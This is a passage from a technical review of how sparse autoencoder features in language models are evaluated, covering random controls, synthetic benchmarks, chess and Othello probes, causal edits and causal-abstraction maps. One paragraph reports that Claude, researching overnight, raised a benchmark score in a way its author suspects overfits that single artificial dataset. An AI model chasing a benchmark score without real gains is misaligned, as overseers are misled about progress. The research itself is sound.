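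Shi and colleagues review work on chess that found an even larger difference. In a transformer trained on lists of chess moves, researchers can check latents against the actual board position. The best SAEs scored 0.48 for identifying board properties with single latents and 0.85 for reconstructing the board from latents. SAEs on a random transformer of the same design scored 0.11 and 0.01. But a high score on an individual property can be misleading. Probes on a random network identified castling rights with a score of 0.89, because castling rights correlate with the move number and with the way the moves are written down.

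### What a pass or a failure licenses

If the control scores as well as the trained version, researchers can't cite that score as evidence about the part they randomised. They also can't conclude that the trained part is wrong, because an SAE could find every true feature and still tie with a random one on a test that can't distinguish them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

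If the trained version does clearly better, something it learned contributes to the score, which chance, dictionary size and network architecture alone are unlikely to explain. But the learned directions can still be wrong. Explained variance passed all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, yet the SAE that merges the two features in the dog-and-poodle example would also easily beat random directions on that metric. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of correction "a low bar" and points out that many incompatible explanations may fit the same network. If they all beat a random control, it can't be used to choose between them.

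### Running a control

1. **Choose the part that the claim is about.** For a claim about learned computation, randomise the network and train a new SAE. For a claim about directions, freeze the decoder. For a claim about when latents fire, freeze the encoder.

2. **Keep everything else equal.** Use the same data, dictionary size, L0 and amount of tuning. When randomising a network, match the size of the trained weights. Heap and colleagues found that networks with redrawn weights of the trained size resembled the trained network more than its original starting weights did, so the starting weights alone can exaggerate the effect of training.

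3. **Check that both the control and the score work.** A control that failed to train makes any SAE look good. The score should also have room to move, unlike the editing scores near 0.5. If it divides by a quantity that differs between networks, compare that quantity too. Shi and colleagues mention a SAEBench score that was higher for a random network, possibly because the score is relative to the accuracy of each network's own probes, which started much lower there.

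4. **Repeat the random draw.** With B draws, of which b score at least as well as the trained version, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Three draws can't give a value below 0.25, while 20 can give 0.048. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed on one GPU, 20 draws would take 240 GPU-hours, so a smaller model or dictionary may be the practical choice. Shuffled labels and rotations need no retraining of the network.

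5. **Measure the noise in the evaluation itself.** In the audit of SAEBench by Chanin, repeating an evaluation on the same SAE gave standard deviations between 0.2% and 23% of the score, according to Shi and colleagues. A difference of 3% could be meaningful on one score and worthless on another.

6. **Report how much of the score the control keeps.** The useful ratio is (control − floor)/(trained − floor), where the floor is the result of guessing or of an edit with no effect. In the table, the frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's gain on one-latent probing but only 25% on causal editing. Give the ratio for every score, layer and control separately, since taking the best control for each score can combine results that no single control achieved.

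## Testing a score where the true features are known

A random control can show that a score depends on something the SAE learned, but not that the SAE learned the right thing. To test that, researchers need a case where they already know the features. They can generate activations from features they chose, train SAEs on those activations, and compare each SAE's score with how well it recovered the features. If SAEs with higher scores don't recover the features better, the score is a poor guide even under these conditions. Researchers can also study a network trained on a board game, where the rules determine the state of the board after every move.

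### High explained variance with few features recovered

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. For comparison, the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35.

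In the first version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs (JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent) had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the other designs did not fail for lack of information in the data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves training less room for alternative solutions because it applies its limit strictly to every input, whereas BatchTopK applies its limit only on average over a batch.

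In the second version, some features occurred in about one input in 16 and others in one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in practice. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Explained variance therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in recovery.

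This is partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences in the team's distribution, so an SAE that finds only those can reproduce much of the variation. It can also approximate part of the rest, because some of its 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions will usually point in roughly the right direction.

Near-perfect reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that none of 200 SAEs trained on data with 256 known features recovered all of them. In what the paper calls the "diffuse phase", SAEs had reconstruction error close to the minimum but matched fewer than 4% of the features. These SAEs used about ten times as many latents at once as there were active features, and an SAE with that many can reconstruct accurately without the right directions.

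An SAE with lower reconstruction error can even recover fewer of the true features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* studies SAEs trained on a toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions, with fewer than two active on average. A TopK SAE with 13 active latents had a reconstruction error of 0.0003 and recovered 11% of the features. Another with four active latents had 34 times the error but recovered all the features.

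### Finding the direction and firing at the right time

These tests compare directions, but a latent should also fire when its feature is present. In the same toy network, some features come in pairs with opposite directions, w and −w. A latent with direction w has an absolute cosine of 1 with both, so a common criterion counts both as recovered. But latent strengths can't be negative, so the latent fires only for the feature with direction w. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features had a matching latent that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a badly trained one.

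Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore report two measures of recovery in SynthSAEBench. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching, as in PW-MCC, but with the true directions in place of a second dictionary. The second treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

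F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator includes several complications that Korznikov and colleagues left out. Feature occurrences are correlated, and 10,880 of the 16,384 features form trees in which a feature can occur only if its parent does, as "poodle" requires "dog". Features with the same parent never occur together. About 34 features are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give their SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

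The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974, so the activations contained most of the information that the SAEs failed to isolate. SAEs have a harder task, though, because they are trained without labels.

Explained variance ranked the designs badly here too. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but had poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had good MCC and F1. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that this design uses accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

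### How SCR and TPP work

SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues, includes two scores that should be closer to practical use than reconstruction is. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* introduced both scores, which measure whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact.

In one version of spurious correlation removal (SCR), the steps are:

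1. Train a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. It can use gender as a shortcut.
2. Train a probe for gender and rank the SAE's latents by their effect on it.
3. Set the top N latents to zero and test the first classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.
4. Divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible, which comes from a classifier trained on profession directly.

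If accuracy rises from 60% to 74% and the best possible figure is 95%, the SCR score is 14/35, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data:

1. Choose several related classes, such as four professions, and train a probe for each.
2. For one class, rank the latents by their effect on its probe.
3. Set the top N latents to zero and measure how much accuracy each probe loses.
4. Subtract the other probes' average loss from the loss of the chosen probe, and average the result over the classes.

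If the nurse probe loses 30 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the result for nurses is 0.28.

In TPP, the same probe both chooses the latents and grades their removal. If P is the vector of the probe's weights and d_a the direction of latent a, the ranking uses

I(a) = (d_a·P) × (average strength of a on the class − average strength elsewhere)

Because the probe is linear, the sum of I(a) over all latents equals the gap between the probe's average output on the class and its average output elsewhere, when both are computed from the SAE's reconstruction. Removing the top N latents removes the N largest terms from this sum. If those terms are positive, the gap must shrink, and the probe will usually lose accuracy, whether or not the latents are features of the network.

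TPP is only partly circular, because the size of the loss and the damage to the other probes can still vary. Suppose the gap is 10. If three latents contribute 6, 3 and 1, removing the best two leaves a gap of 1. If a hundred latents contribute 0.1 each, removing two leaves 9.8. TPP measures how concentrated the probe's evidence is. Concentrated evidence doesn't show that the latents have recovered the true features, because a single latent that mixes "nurse", "woman" and "hospital" could also concentrate it very well.

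### Comparing the scores with true recovery

Chanin tested both scores, along with sparse probing, on 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data. The SAEs covered five designs at seven levels of sparsity. The tasks used known features in place of professions and other labelled concepts. Some tasks combined two or three features, because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature of the network.

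The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC. A correlation of 1 means both put the SAEs in the same order. With 35 SAEs, a score unrelated to MCC would typically have a correlation within about 0.2 of zero. "Common features" are the 4,096 most frequent, which Chanin assumes the SAEs roughly learn. The rarer features are a negative control, because a score should not depend on features the SAE lacks the capacity to learn.

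| Score and task | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents), single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents), combinations of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500), common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500), rarer features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500), common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

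Sparse probing tracks recovery fairly well, but it distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single common features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its standard setting of N = 10, TPP was unrelated to MCC and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1. TPP tracked MCC better on the features that the SAEs had no room for. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to the way latents mix common and rare features.

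Chanin compared 35 trained SAEs with an "oracle" whose latents have the true directions of the 4,096 common features and fire with exactly the right strengths. With N = 10 latents removed, SCR scored 11 of the trained SAEs above the oracle, although it looked acceptable when only the trained SAEs were compared. With N = 500, the order was largely reversed, and SAEs with better recovery tended to score lower. One plausible reason is that a good dictionary keeps the unwanted concept in one or two latents, so removing 500 also deletes many unrelated ones.

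Chanin also varied the generator and found that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. This range is weaker evidence than it sounds because each variant had only five trained SAEs. With five items, even an unrelated score typically has a rank correlation about 0.5 above or below zero.

### Checks on a real language model

TPP and SCR can distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, even though they are poor at ranking SAEs that work. Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent fired as before but contributed the wrong direction. With N = 10, TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. The causal-editing score also dropped sharply.

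Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores did not change beyond noise, because they use only the latents' firing. This qualifies the good result for sparse probing in the table. Its score follows MCC, which measures directions, presumably because ordinary training improves firing and directions together. When the decoder is frozen, training cannot improve the directions, and sparse probing gives a good score to an SAE whose directions are random.

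Chanin also trained four SAEs on Gemma for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them along the way. After the first 100 million tokens, TPP declined for all four when N was 50 or more, and SCR declined for two of them even at N = 10. The paper that introduced the scores reported that both rise during training, but its SAEs trained on only about 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million. Both reports can be right if the scores rise quickly and then slowly fall.

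Chanin treats a decline in a score during training as a sign that the score is faulty. This assumes that more training gives better features, which is doubtful because training optimises reconstruction and sparsity, and these can favour composites. The two checks also give conflicting results for TPP at N = 500, which declines during training on Gemma but has a correlation of 0.60 with MCC on the artificial data. The evidence against SCR at large N is stronger, because SCR fails both checks.

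Noise is a simpler problem. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one SAE and calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, if each is scored once, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The threshold is about 3.93 times the standard deviation between runs, s. For sparse probing with a single latent, it was 0.004 when the score averaged over 113 datasets and 0.035 in the original version with five. At N = 10, it was 0.031 for SCR and about 0.04 for TPP, although the SAE's whole TPP score was only 0.025. Scoring each SAE three times lowers the threshold to about 2.3s by Chanin's formula, not the 1.6s stated in the paper.

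Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR to evaluate SAEs. For comparisons between similar SAEs, that advice seems right.

### Chess and Othello

Artificial activations don't come from a trained network. Before SAEBench, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried a compromise in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, training SAEs on networks that predict moves in chess and Othello. The chess network was trained on 16 million human games written as lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Its training data didn't include board positions, yet 99.8% of its predicted moves are legal, so it probably tracks where the pieces are.

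The researchers wrote down properties such as "there is a knight on f3" and used them to define two scores. Coverage finds the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 for each property, then averages these F1 scores. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a property with a precision of at least 95%. On another 1,000 games, it predicts the property whenever one of those latents fires, and compares the predicted board with the real one. These were the best results for the positions of the pieces:

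| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the best chess SAE, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but these are still far above the random network's scores. The SAEs have clearly captured something the network learned. They also score well below the probes, so the network represents more about the board than the SAEs isolate.

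Reconstruction is higher than coverage because a latent can be precise without being complete. A latent that fires only for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" indicates both properties correctly but misses positions with just one of them. Enough such latents can rebuild the board even if none corresponds to a single piece on a single square. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a different rule for rebuilding the board could give qualitatively different results.

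They also found a shortcut that could have spoiled the test. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so one can guess much of the board from the position in the text alone. An SAE on the chess network's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when the test included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it didn't. Excluding these pieces lowered the linear probes' score only from 0.99 to 0.98. The main results therefore exclude them.

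Scores for properties that involve strategy are still vulnerable to shortcuts. Probes could read castling rights even from the random network, and SAEs on that network had a reconstruction score of 0.75 for them. For whether the player to move still has a queen, SAEs scored 0.95 on the random network and 0.97 on the trained one, presumably because the list of moves often reveals the answer. For whether the player is in check, they scored 0 on the random network and 1.00 on the trained one. An average over all the strategic properties would hide these differences.

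Coverage can also be high because a property is common. If the property is present in a fraction q of positions, a latent that always fires has a recall of 1 and a precision of q, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.52 at q = 0.35. Coverage for "the player can give check" also happens to be 0.52 on the random network, compared with 0.54 on the trained one. Anyone using coverage should report this baseline for each property.

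Despite these problems, the board scores showed a difference that the usual scores did not. SAEs with 8,192 latents had higher coverage and reconstruction than those with 4,096, although they looked no better on loss recovered and L0.

### Where the circularity returns

A board game gives the researcher the exact state of the board, but not how the network represents it. For Othello, Karvonen and colleagues labelled squares "mine" and "the opponent's" rather than black and white, because linear probes work much better with those labels. If they had used colours, an SAE that had found the network's own features would have had poor coverage. Probes can help check the list of properties. For forks and pins, two chess tactics, they reached an F1 of only 0.68 and 0.67, so low SAE scores on these may mean that the network barely represents them. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network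 uses the property as a unit.

With artificial activations, the researcher knows the features exactly but must choose how they behave. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how they are correlated or how much they overlap, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns". These choices can affect which design comes out best. Matryoshka SAEs recover features best on SynthSAEBench but were among the three designs that failed Korznikov and colleagues' test. On the chess network, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that they did about as well as other designs when L0 was 150 or lower, and somewhat worse above that.

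The hierarchy in SynthSAEBench suits Matryoshka SAEs, but it may not explain their lead, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the lead persisted when they changed the hierarchy's depth. The tests also differ in the number of latents relative to features and in how they count a recovery. Shi and colleagues caution that recovery percentages from such different tests are not estimates of one common rate.

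Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use their benchmark to rule out weak designs, which assumes that the artificial case is easier in every way that matters. That is not obvious. By the rough formula k log(d/k), a decoder that searches for sparse solutions needs about 100 dimensions to read 3,200 features with 20 active at once. Korznikov and colleagues used exactly 100, so their features may be more crowded than those in a real layer. TopK's 99.9% answers this objection when features are equally common, but not when their frequencies are uneven, because even TopK missed most of them in that version. SynthSAEBench leaves more room, with 768 dimensions when the formula requires about 210.

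This kind of test is better at ruling out scores than designs. If a perfect dictionary scores lower than 11 imperfect ones, a higher score does not always mean better recovery. It might still do so on language models, but anyone who relies on the score there has to give a reason. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the score may depend on some property of the generator that language models lack. For example, sparse probing passed its negative control on the standard SynthSAEBench data but failed it on variants in which features fired more often or varied more in strength. On those variants, its scores on features that the SAEs had no room for correlated with MCC at about 0.7, compared with 0.23 on the standard data.

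A benchmark with known features can also become a training target. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how the AI model Claude, working overnight, raised the best F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.95. The post's author suspects that much of the gain came from over-optimising for that one artificial dataset, and had not yet verified that it carries over to language models. The proposed remedy is a collection of data generators with different properties. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses 16 configurations, with four to 16 times as many features as dimensions. But it draws the features independently and with equal probability, so it doesn't test how well a method handles features that are rare or imply one another.

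## Evidence that was not used to find the features

A researcher can try to break the circle by finding features in one way and testing them in another. An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct activations, for example, and never sees what happens to the network's output when someone changes a single latent. If the output changes as the latent's label predicts, the evidence comes from outside the training. How much it proves depends on the claim. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

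| Level | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation carries some information about the feature | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor without access to the activation |
| 2. Accessibility | A given type of decoder can read the feature accurately | A linear probe, for instance, reaches a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | The learned direction is the feature's own, up to order, sign and scale | A match with known features |
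| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the activation | The network behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour through the claimed pathway | Edits to the feature have the expected effect |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account describes the network's own computation | Correct predictions about changes that the researcher did not use to build the account |

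A claim can hold at one level and fail at a lower one. For example, steering along a mixture of "dog" and "poodle" may well make a model write about dogs, even though the mixture is neither feature. Success at level 4 also doesn't guarantee much at the levels around it, because the raw coordinates of a layer pass level 4 regardless of what the network's features are.

### What an edit can show

Researchers usually test level 5 by editing activations while the network runs. They can ablate a feature, steer with its direction, or swap its value for the one it has on another input (also called patching).

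Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests to show which claims such experiments support. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If editing the layer makes the model refuse more often, the edit affects refusal on the tested prompts, but this doesn't show that the edited part is the refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new ways of tricking the model. A researcher might also claim that a certain edit would have stopped the model from answering a particular prompt. That claim holds only for that prompt unless the researcher also has a model of how the parts interact.

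An SAE adds a complication because its reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, 85% when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and 80% when the researcher also removes one latent. Only the last five points come from removing the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this problem by leaving the reconstruction error in place. If z_j is the strength of latent j before the edit and z'_j its strength afterwards, the new activation is

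x' = x + Σ (z'_j − z_j) d_j

The edit does not change anything the SAE failed to capture. The edited activation may still be unlike anything the network normally produces, so Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend using naturally occurring replacement values, comparing the edit with others of the same size, and measuring effects on behaviour that should not change.

RAVEL, the source of the causal-editing scores in the random controls, includes this last check by averaging a cause score, for changing the intended answer, and an isolation score, for preserving the others. Making no edit scores 0.5, and so does replacing the whole activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo, because that changes all the other answers along with the intended one. A score therefore has to be well above 0.5 to show that the edit isolates an attribute.

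The size of an edit's effect does not directly measure a feature's importance, because the rest of the network also responds. Hu and colleagues report that when researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate, and the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs. A feature that the network normally uses may therefore seem dispensable. Research on zebra finches shows the opposite error. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so it exaggerates the region's contribution.

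Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a component's causal relevance, which a change in output can establish, from its causal role, which is what the component does. To test a role, they want researchers to state the operation in advance and predict where its effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. For example, a latent that supposedly stores a name for later use should have a larger effect where the model retrieves the name than on the words in between.

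### Sparse control of a known circuit

Makelov and colleagues keep labels out of the intervention in their test on sentences about Mary and John. Three attributes matter for predicting that John gave the book to Mary: the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order in which they first appear. To change one attribute, the researchers take a second sentence that differs only in that attribute and record its activation. They then search for a few latents to remove from the original sentence's activation, and a few to add from the second's, that bring the original activation as close as possible to the second. They check whether the model's prediction after this edit agrees with the one it makes when the second activation replaces the original entirely.

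The search minimises distance between activations and doesn't use the model's prediction, so the prediction remains a separate test. What anyone thinks the latents mean doesn't matter either. But the search could still succeed trivially by changing a very large number of latents or by replacing almost the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore report both the number of latents changed and how much of the reconstruction they accounted for.

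To find out what is achievable, the team built a dictionary from the three attributes. The feature for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences with that recipient, minus the average over all sentences. Replacing one such feature with another always gave at least 80% agreement with the full swap. This is good evidence for the three attributes, because the team computed the features by averaging and did not tune them to control the output. If an SAE fails this test, a lack of suitable directions can't be the reason.

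The SAEs did worse. With SAEs trained on sentences from this task, editing two to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. The test was mostly uninformative for the giver's name, because the unedited model already agreed with the full swap in many cases. With SAEs trained on general web text, a noticeable effect often required editing 32 or more latents, and some of these edits discarded nearly the whole reconstruction. The random controls, which were SAEs trained on the task with frozen random decoders, did about as well as the web-text SAEs and much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the task.

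Makelov and colleagues also repeated the edits using only the latents that best matched an attribute. For the SAEs trained on the task, this worked nearly as well as searching for latents without regard to their meanings. This gives the interpretations some support beyond the activations that suggested them. The full test still relies on people to choose the attributes, and it can only compare dictionaries on behaviour that researchers already understand fairly well.

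### Large variance, small effect

A direction with large variance weighs heavily in an SAE's squared error even if later layers barely respond to it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found an example in GPT-2 Small by comparing ordinary SAEs with SAEs they trained "end to end". An end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the model's output probabilities when its reconstruction replaces the activations of its layer, rather than to match those activations. One version also learns to keep the activations of later layers close to the originals.

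The team plotted the latents of an ordinary SAE and of this second, end-to-end version on a map that places similar directions close together. One region of the map for layer 10 contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only two from the end-to-end one. The latents had no obvious theme in common, but they all pointed away from the direction along which the layer's activations vary most. The activation has a huge value along this direction at the first token of a text, but at later tokens the exact value hardly affects the output. When the team replaced the value at later tokens with one from another text, the output probabilities changed by only 0.01 in KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The same replacement along any of the other 29 highest-variance directions caused a larger change.

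So many of the ordinary SAE's latents represented variation that the model mostly doesn't use. This doesn't show that all 593 latents are useless, because the experiment tested only the component they share. Each latent also points partly in other directions, and some latents had a clear meaning.

End-to-end training also gave sparser dictionaries. At layer 6, the ordinary SAE used about 69 latents per token, while the end-to-end version that also preserves later layers used 37 and did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. The language model's loss is at least a partly independent check on an ordinary SAE, but an end-to-end SAE is trained to match the model's output, so good predictions mainly show that training worked.

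Braun and colleagues reply to this objection that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a fair defence of the training method, but it doesn't make the training target an independent test of the result. When they trained the SAE only on the output, it needed just 27.5 latents per token for about the same loss of performance, but the network's activations in later layers were much further from the originals. The model may therefore have reached similar predictions by a different route. Adding the later layers to the training target reduces this risk, but those layers can then no longer serve as an independent check. Editing individual latents would still provide new evidence.

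### Directions chosen for their effect

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, chooses directions by their effect on the model's output. The method measures how a tiny change in a layer's activation would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. It averages this response over token positions and a thousand texts, then applies the matrix that the model uses to turn final activations into scores for each possible token. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction, which is the change that, on average, does most to make the model produce that token now or later.

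In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model chose soccer. When they swapped the J-lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". They then tested whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into two parts, the closest combination of 16 J-lens directions and the remainder.

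The J-lens part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet swapping that part put the intended answer among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure J-lens directions. The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-lens directions in later layers. A score based on variance would have favoured the remainder, even though it had almost no effect on the answer.

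The comparison rescaled the two parts to equal size. The J-lens part had 6.5% of the vector's squared length, or about a quarter of its length, so the rescaling enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% is therefore the effect of a push of a given size in that direction, not the share of the model's normal behaviour that the J-lens part explains.

The low share of activation variance that J-lens directions explain is not surprising by itself. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The method selects J-lens directions for their effect on words, so it is also unsurprising that they control which word the model reports. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that some relationship is expected by construction. The naming experiment is therefore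 partly circular as evidence that the model has a special store of concepts.

Reasoning with an intermediate step is a better test. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model can first identify France, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In these tests, swapping the intermediate concept changed the final answer to match. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, considers whether this could happen just because the directions for France and Paris are similar. If so, swapping the answer itself should work at least as well. Swapping the intermediate concept worked considerably better in the relevant middle layers, which counts against that explanation. In the reviewer's replication on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts,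 so the evidence there is weaker.

The reviewer finds the J-lens more reliable for observing concepts than for editing them. Each direction is a noisy estimate, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind, and a stronger edit also amplifies the error. In long answers, suppressing the word "evaluation" may change the model's behavior because the model no longer writes that word and reads it back, not because its earlier recognition of the test has changed. The basic method also has no separate direction for a concept that has no single token.

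### A successful edit along an unused route

An edit can work exactly as predicted and still identify the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from earlier work by Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda on swapping activations along a single direction. To see how this can happen, suppose a layer has three coordinates, a, b and c, and the network's output is c + 2b. Coordinates a and c are both 1 when a concept is present and both −1 when it is absent, while b is always 0. The network therefore gets the concept from c, and a has no effect on the output.

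Suppose a researcher tests the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve c. The activation is (−1, 0, −1) without the concept and (1, 0, 1) with it. Giving the first activation the second one's value along this direction adds (1, 1, 0) to it, which makes it (0, 1, −1). The output changes from −1 to 1, just as it would if the network stored the concept along this direction. But the information about the concept came from a, and b, which is normally inactive, passed it to the output.

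Two further checks would expose this. Swapping only a or only b changes nothing, and b is never 1 on an ordinary input. Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the illusion argument in a 2024 reply. A useless component does not always make a direction illusory. If b normally increased with the concept, the same edit would act partly through a route that the network uses. The change in output is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to show which one applies.

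### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Some researchers use causal abstraction to test a whole algorithm instead of a single feature. They write down the steps a network might follow and look for parts of its activations that behave like the variables in those steps. For the sentences about two people, one proposed variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. An alignment map converts the activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for that variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another sentence, converts the result back into an activation, and lets the network continue. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

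The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to increase this accuracy. Effects on the output therefore help select the coordinates, as in end-to-end SAEs, so only new cases can provide independent evidence. Most studies also limit the map to linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this limit, a suitable map exists between almost any algorithm for a task and any network that performs it. The main conditions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps.

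The proof uses the fact that the activation still determines the input, so an unrestricted map can recover any information the algorithm requires. After the replacement, the map can convert the new coordinates into an activation that produces the required answer. The network need not normally use the algorithm's variables to produce its answers.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the sentences about two people. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also tested a small network on deciding whether two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the network's intermediate variables seemed easy to find in the early layers and much harder in the third. With nonlinear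 maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map.

A causal test therefore needs an assumption about how the network encodes information. The theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but that restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so success can't simply be cited as proof of it. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, while a flexible map was almost perfectly accurate throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear encoding, but they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Even the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the network, so it too may have learned part of the task.

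They also note that a map's existence does not guarantee that it will work on new data. Their learned maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. Testing only on new sentences with familiar names would have missed this failure. The test cases have to differ from the training set in a way that should not affect the proposed algorithm but would affect a map that had memorised details of that set.

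*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) builds its reply on this distinction. It accepts that even a very complicated map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, since someone can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But an explanation should also help predict behaviour on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and learns to say "yes" when both pairs match or neither does. A child who has learned the general rule and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A complicated map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows.

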